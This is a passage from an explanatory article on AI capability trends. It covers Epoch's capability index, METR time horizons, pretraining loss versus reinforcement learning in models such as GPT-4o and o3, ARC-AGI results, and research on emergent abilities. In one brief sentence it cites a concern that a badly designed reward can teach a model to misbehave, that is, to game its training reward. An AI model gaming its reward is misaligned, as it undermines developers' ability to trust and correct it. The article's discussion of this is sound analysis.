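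The size of the first break depends on where the earlier period starts, according to a rough calculation from Epoch's published scores. Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021, GPT-3.5 scored 119 in March 2022, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024. Up to April 2024, the best score rose by 7.8 points a year if the period starts with GLaM, but by only 4.2 if it starts three months later with GPT-3.5. From April 2024 to November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year, roughly two or four times the earlier rate, depending on the starting model.

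In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how well each one predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A single straight line did worse than curves that allow for a speed-up on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so Epoch suspects that reasoning models caused the change. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

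The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training them for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, so it could easily have missed a speed-up. The three measures that did show a speed-up consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

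Both series kept rising in 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed these tasks because its older set had become too easy. It had warned on its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

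Epoch reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Progress looks less impressive on work that software can't check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates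 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies, but that comparison covers only June to October 2026.

### Running the trend back to GPT-3

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a convenient starting point for extrapolating backward, because METR measured its time horizon at 60 minutes and it was the leading model in March 2025. GPT-3 came out about 57 months earlier. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have doubled 15.8 times over that period, which puts GPT-3's horizon at about 0.06 seconds. A doubling every seven months gives 8.1 doublings and a GPT-3 horizon of about 13 seconds. The same calculation works for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

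| Model | Announced | METR's figure | Seven-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5–5.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 35 seconds |

The slower trend's estimate of GPT-3's time horizon is off by a factor of 1.4, and the faster trend's by a factor of about 145. The faster trend's estimate is well below the horizon METR measured for GPT-2, a weaker model.

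The slower trend's success is a weak test because METR included these models when it fitted the seven-month figure. But Kwa and colleagues ran a proper backward fit in 2025. They left out the single-step tasks, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025, and found that it agreed with the longer trend since 2019. Growth in the recent period was about 20% faster, which would put GPT-3 at about 4 seconds. So in early 2025, a fit to recent models still gave a reasonable estimate for GPT-3, but by late 2026 it no longer did.

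The comparison also crosses different sets of tasks. METR never tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger set of January 2026, and joined their old values to the new series. That set lowered the horizon of the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The November 2026 figure rests on yet another set. GPT-3's own value is also second-hand. The original model was no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent. (Wu and Tang's evidence for 2020 likewise came from a later model.)

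None of this could plausibly produce a 145-fold error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A systematic error in those times could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A value of 0.06 seconds couldn't be measured on METR's tasks anyway, since the shortest takes a person about one second.

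The recent ECI trend also fails to fit earlier models, but less clearly. Extending the recent rate of 16.6 points a year back from April 2024 gives a top score of about 89 for December 2021, when GLaM scored 109. But GLaM was evaluated on few of the tests, and the uncertainty range for its score is 89 to 116.

### Mythos Preview and the choice of break

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using internal tests as well as public ones. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of its earlier models. The estimated size of the speed-up depended on which model Anthropic treated as the start of the new trend.

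| Start of the new trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same data, and their breaks are only one major release apart. A late break leaves very few models after it, so the new slope depends heavily on their release dates. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview is roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier, a rate of about 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been about 24.

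Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. An analyst who follows only the best model at each date would leave out Opus 4.7 and see a sharp acceleration, while one who follows the Opus models would see no acceleration.

Later models gave better evidence of a lasting change. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI assistance with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

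METR rejected the idea that Mythos caused a single jump with no lasting change in pace. However, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. METR's own line rises by 29 points a year. If the old slope was half that, the two fits differ by only about five points after a year, so it would take more releases to tell them apart.

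### Do the scales have equal units?

All these rates assume that a point, or a doubling, represents the same amount of progress everywhere on its scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do. On the ECI, the logistic function determines the distances between models. For a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. Another S-shaped function might fit the scores equally well but give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because it would not change the broad shape of the trend.

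How much progress time horizons show depends heavily on whether ability is measured in hours or in their logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were measured in hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm avoids that conclusion, but it is also a choice of scale.

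Lewis's more serious objection is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. A long task is a chain of short steps, so its score can be much more sensitive to improvement. If a model's success rate on each step rises 5 points, from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises 24 points, from 12% to 36%. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps, and Lewis finds that the speed-up began at about the time models moved beyond them. Many of the tests added to the ECI since 2024 are in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. The two series may therefore agree about 2024 because they share a flaw. In the ECI, the slope α should correct for sharper tests, but only if every test follows the same basic curve.

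Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated task difficulty from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, instead of assuming that it rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in time horizons over that period probably overstates the improvement.

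But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their time horizons, their chart was almost identical to METR's original. The easy stretch also can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, because all of that growth lies above it. This only partly answers Lewis, since the estimated abilities also depend on a logistic function.

WeirdML's steady trend doesn't settle the matter either. It could mean that the speed-up was limited to skills developers had trained for, as Epoch suggests. But Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply, so on his account it shouldn't show a break.

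Some uses of these trends don't require equal units. A forecast of when a model will complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks can be right or wrong regardless of how well the time horizon measures intelligence. But the claim that capability itself grew faster does require equal units, because a different scale could straighten the bent line since 2019, and the trend fitted to recent models would then also fit earlier ones. The Performance Law's residuals have the same problem.

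### A faster trend under the same law

Even if the speed-up is real, the relationship between compute and performance may not have changed. Suppose score = 10 × log₁₀(C) − 170 throughout, where C is compute, but developers go from multiplying their compute by ten every two years to doing so every year. Scores would then rise by 10 points a year instead of 5.

| Year | Training compute | Score | Trend in time fitted to 2024–2026 |
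|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10²² | 50 | 30 |
| 2022 | 10²³ | 60 | 50 |
| 2024 | 10²⁴ | 70 | 70 |
| 2025 | 10²⁵ | 80 | 80 |
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 90 | 90 |

A compute law fitted to the last three years predicts the 2020 score exactly, while the trend over time predicts a score 20 points too low. Progress per year doubled although nobody found a better method. Wu and Tang's result is therefore compatible with a later speed-up. But the scores would look the same if compute had grown steadily and methods had begun to improve faster, so a trend over time can't show whether faster compute growth or faster improvement in methods caused the speed-up.

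The article *METR Time Horizons* favours an explanation based partly on compute. It predicted that the tenfold yearly growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute. A developer can multiply that share by ten without a much bigger budget while it is small, but not once it is large. In November 2026, METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

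## Models with the same pretraining loss and different abilities: GPT-4o and o3

Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to isolating what caused the speed-up of 2024, which a trend over time can't do. GPT-4o, from May 2024, answers questions directly, while o3, from April 2025, is a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses are 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 points on one capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

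OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The scores come from a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. They are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026) and 凤凰网科技 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Scores on that version aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, but Epoch AI's public index puts the models in the same order, with a slightly smaller gap.

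| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

The base models of GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, so most of the difference in their abilities must have arisen after pretraining. Nearly a year of post-training improvements other than reasoning training also separates the two, but the public scores suggest that these mattered less. Updates to GPT-4o between May and November 2024 added only 1.5 points, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 135.2 in September and the full o1 scored 142.3 in December.

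Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, and their scores on the internal index are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The bigger rise came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length. The gain was smaller for DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139.3 on the public index, less than three points above the March 2025 version of V3, which has the same base model. DeepSeek had used some of R1's training methods on that version of V3, so the comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning added.

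### Why the loss doesn't move

During reinforcement learning, a model might make eight attempts at a mathematics problem with a checkable answer and get two right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training software makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the tokens of the six failures less probable, in proportion to 0.25. After many thousands of problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as trying a second method or rechecking a calculation, become more common.

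Developers measure the pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can't change it. Measuring the loss again afterwards probably wouldn't show the gain in ability either. The loss is an average over every token of existing text, and most text contains finished work without the false starts that led to it. Practice at finding answers does little to help a model predict the next token of someone else's code. Reasoning before each prediction doesn't help much either. OpenAI found that a chain of thought doesn't lower perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

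The habits help when the model can write enough tokens to use them. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer does about a hundred times as much computation as one that answers directly. Some of that computation goes into catching mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step problem 36% of the time. If checking fixes half of its errors, the success rate per step rises to 97.5% and the model completes the problem 60% of the time, without any new knowledge.

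A law that takes only pretraining loss or pretraining compute therefore underestimates the scores of reasoning models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. A straight line through those two models predicts 128 for o3, 21 points below its real score. The backward fit overestimates by as much, since a line with the same slope through o3 predicts 148 for GPT-4o. This problem did not arise for the Performance Law, because Wu and Tang published it a month before o1-preview came out.

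The law still doesn't fit if C includes the operations used in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model, yet GPT-5 scored almost 13 points higher on the public index. An operation used for reinforcement learning evidently improved ability more at that time than one used for pretraining, so a law would need a separate term for each. Total compute has become a poor guide to ability at Anthropic too. 机器之心 reports, citing a post by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less.

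### Pachocki and Kaplan on loss as a yardstick

Pachocki thinks reinforcement learning and similar methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities, and it doesn't saturate as exams do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it might help them anticipate abilities that nobody has tested yet.

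Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. He adds that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no expense, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan also fears that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

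Both men published their companies' losses across generations. OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

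Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 gives them, include scores for most of the models.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
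| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Within Anthropic's 2026 models, loss predicts scores better than Kaplan's objection might suggest. The seven models from June to November form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss also has the higher score. The exception is the unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower.

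However, loss fell as post-training improved in these models, just as compute rose with date in earlier data. Ivanov tried to separate their effects using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress didn't depend on better pretraining. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's figures, since they come from a small sample of its own code.

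This is another year term, but it covers only what happens after pretraining. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the term describes how post-training improved once developers already knew how to train models to reason. The gap of 18.5 points between GPT-4o and o3 on the public index equals almost three years of progress at that rate. If open models are a fair guide to OpenAI's, introducing reasoning was therefore a much bigger step than any in the trend that followed.

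### Two measures that sped up at different times

In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in trend. This is the reverse of the case of GPT-4o and o3, whose abilities differ at the same loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times.

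Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and improving at this can raise test scores while the loss stays the same. The balance between gains from token use and gains from pretraining may have shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. If so, OpenAI's scores rose mainly through better use of tokens up to 2025 and more through better pretraining in 2026, and an index combining the two would climb fairly steadily throughout. This is still a hypothesis, and METR published it as a note with less review than its full reports.

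The break in the loss curve may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss after a long flat stretch was OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's losses had kept falling before 2026, and their fall sped up less sharply, as we would expect if gw is right.

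Pretraining loss can rank models from one developer if their post-training is similar, but it failed for GPT-4.5 and o3 because their post-training differed. Loss also doesn't predict particular abilities. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

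### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known claim that o3 was a different kind of model came from the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable, but GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o about 5% when prompted directly.

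In December 2024 Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, reported that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities and wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had. He noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize first estimated that six attempts cost about $20 a puzzle. Its estimates for 1,024 attempts varied widely, and a later estimate was about $4,500 a puzzle.

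The rise from 5% to 87.5% exaggerates the difference between the models. OpenAI had trained the preview on the test task, using most of the public practice puzzles. GPT-4o could also score far higher with more computation. Earlier in 2024, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having it write large numbers of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. That puts GPT-4o's score with heavy computation much closer to o3's, though it doesn't make the two models equivalent, because Greenblatt supplied the search procedure and much of the prompting himself, whereas o3 had learned how to search.

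The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also differed from the preview. ARC Prize found that it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at the medium setting and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025. The index scores of 149 and 146.8 are for this released version, not the preview that scored 87.5%.

Later models passed the preview's score at a much lower cost. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original puzzles at $11.64 per puzzle, roughly 390 times less than the later estimate for o3. In February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The leading models scored below 1% when it opened in March 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6. What looked like a new ability in 2024 had become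 routine on one kind of puzzle within about a year, but it did not immediately carry over to the next kind.

### A new quantity with its own curve

If reinforcement learning and test-time compute are new inputs, scores should rise smoothly as developers add more of them. OpenAI's researchers described such a relationship when they discussed o1 with Sequoia Capital, whose summary mentions "strong test-time compute scaling laws". The public ECI scores also rise in stages, from 128 for GPT-4o to 135 for o1-preview, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. OpenAI staff said that o3 took about ten times the training compute of o1, probably counting only the reinforcement learning. If so, ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would add 4 to 7 points, depending on the index, but two models are too few to establish a scaling law.

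Such a curve could also have appeared at different companies at different times. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer observes that the slope of each company's ECI trend roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. The writer suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic began it on that scale later. METR thinks that AI help with research caused Anthropic's speed-up, and the question can't be settled from the public scores alone.

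Test-time compute may cover two different things. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model keeps improving when it uses more computation on a task than it ever did in training. Let N be the number of operations such that tasks using more than N took up only 1% of the training compute. In the first kind of scaling, extra computation helps only up to about N. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were like this. In the second kind, which he calls compute extrapolation, performance continues to rise beyond N.

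He describes the second kind by its ceiling, the multiple of N at which gains end, and its slope, the fraction of the expected gain that the model keeps beyond N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N after gaining 10 points for each tenfold increase. The old trend predicts 70% at 100 times N, so if the model scores 60%, its slope is 0.5. Tillman believes that developers began to master this only within the past year and perhaps only in some fields. It should be easiest in mathematics and hacking, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Outsiders can't check this directly, because companies don't publish how much computation their models spent per task in training.

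With the first kind, a model has something like a maximum score, which researchers can try to predict with a fitted law. With the second, the score depends on the tester's budget, and a test with a small budget could miss most of what the model can do.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A smooth curve doesn't show whether the abilities are new, since reinforcement learning might only make existing ones more reliable. One way to find out is to give the base model many attempts at each problem, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did for several open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The versions trained by reinforcement learning did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when hundreds of attempts were allowed.

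Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can ever solve, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. It solves 1% of the problems on the first attempt, but 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%, within 256 attempts. Suppose the trained model solves 60% of the problems every time and never solves the others, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets.

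The result may reflect how briefly researchers usually train these models. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that its base model had failed in every attempt. Training helped most where the base model had been weakest, and only a little on mathematics problems it could already often solve. Both studies used models much smaller than o3, so neither shows which description fits it.

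For most purposes, the distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. A base model that finds a proof once in a million attempts has the ability only if someone can pay for all the attempts and recognize the correct one. Otherwise the user gets nothing, even though the Brier score and other measures of hidden knowledge would detect some ability. Making such an ability dependable can therefore produce results that were unaffordable with the base model, even if it could already produce every step.

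The evidence suggests that GPT-4o and o3 differ mainly in a new quantity, how much a model gains from extra computation at test time, rather than by a sudden change of kind. o1 falls between them on both indexes, and GPT-4o closed much of the gap on ARC-AGI when Greenblatt gave it more computation. The change resembles the move from LSTMs to transformers, which also let developers get more from their compute, and a law fitted before the change could not have predicted it.

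## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Wu and Tang's hope that more computing power might one day make a qualitative difference to machine intelligence resembles an older argument from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could use those laws alone to work out how large systems behave. His first example was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that flips inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips a tenth as often. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, so it keeps a left- or right-handed form that ammonia can't have.

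The same laws govern all four molecules, and the flipping slows gradually across them, so a change can be qualitative without being sudden. Anderson also discussed abrupt changes, such as the onset of superconductivity, but noted that these are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, applied the idea to AI. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. A nuclear reaction starts suddenly once enough uranium is packed densely together, while people took up specialized work gradually as populations grew. One of his AI examples was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had explicitly trained it to do. He concluded that extrapolating trends is an unreliable way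 to predict AI, because the trend is toward more such surprises.

### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later researchers use or dispute: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores stay close to chance up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

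One example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. In the GPT-3 family, this ability appeared in the model with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with 2.3 × 10²² operations. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design was to blame and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM then beat guessing without that redesign, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3 needed for the arithmetic.

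The next smaller version of PaLM used about an eighth as much compute, so the scores on Word in Context can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or developed gradually over that eightfold range.

Wei and colleagues also thought the scale at which an ability appears could change. They list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to guessing. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above guessing on all 14, with less training compute than either. Better data may be the reason, since PaLM was trained on more code and more text in languages other than English. If better methods can lower the scale an ability requires, an ability that at first appeared suddenly as models grew can appear a few years later in models of a size that used to lack it.

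### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of success on each, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Its chance of completing the task is then its chance of success on one step raised to the tenth power.

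| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The success rate on the whole task makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily at every step. A small test strengthens this impression. When the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes about one task in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

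The team checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two arithmetic tasks. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, scores jumped as the models grew. When the team instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest model got some answers completely right.

On BIG-Bench, the team found that more than 92% of the abilities another researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two kinds of marking, exact match and multiple choice. That figure means less if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of the two anyway. The team also deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improve smoothly as they grow, but they seem to improve suddenly if an image counts as rebuilt only when the error is below a chosen cut-off.

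Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, not that language models can't have any. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is as useless to an accountant as a sum with five, so the models' arithmetic became useful suddenly even if the underlying skill improved gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, leaves open whether such an ability should still count as emergent.

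### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in ability as pretraining loss fell, rather than as size or compute grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved them at regular intervals, and gave each saved version twelve tests. Models with the same loss got practically the same scores, whatever their size.

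On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The team therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

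The threshold remained when the team replaced accuracy on the two exams with smoother measures. These included the probability a model gives to the right option and the Brier score, which Schaeffer's team had used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with complete certainty averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither needs any knowledge of the subject to get its score. A smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore just mean that a model has become less confident in its guesses. On Du's exams, only the improvement below 0.75 began at the threshold.

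This answers the metric objection well for the exams, but the team didn't run the same check on GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right in a row. Scores also start to rise at a threshold of 2.2 and then climb gradually, which is less abrupt than the word "emergence" suggests.

The threshold depends on more than the subject matter, since training on multiple-choice questions lets much smaller models score above chance on MMLU. Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and model design fixed, and they warn that losses from different datasets aren't comparable. They also say that further thresholds at larger scales aren't guaranteed.

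### Counting very rare successes

If small models only seem to lack an ability because they succeed so rarely, more attempts should reveal it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil to test this. It samples answers to a question until one passes, up to about 100,000 attempts, and then divides passes by attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated success rate of 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly give it zero.

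The team trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of model size. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

success = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. The team fitted this law to its models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, question by question, and used it to predict the scores of the largest one.

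| Test | Predicted score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first set of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
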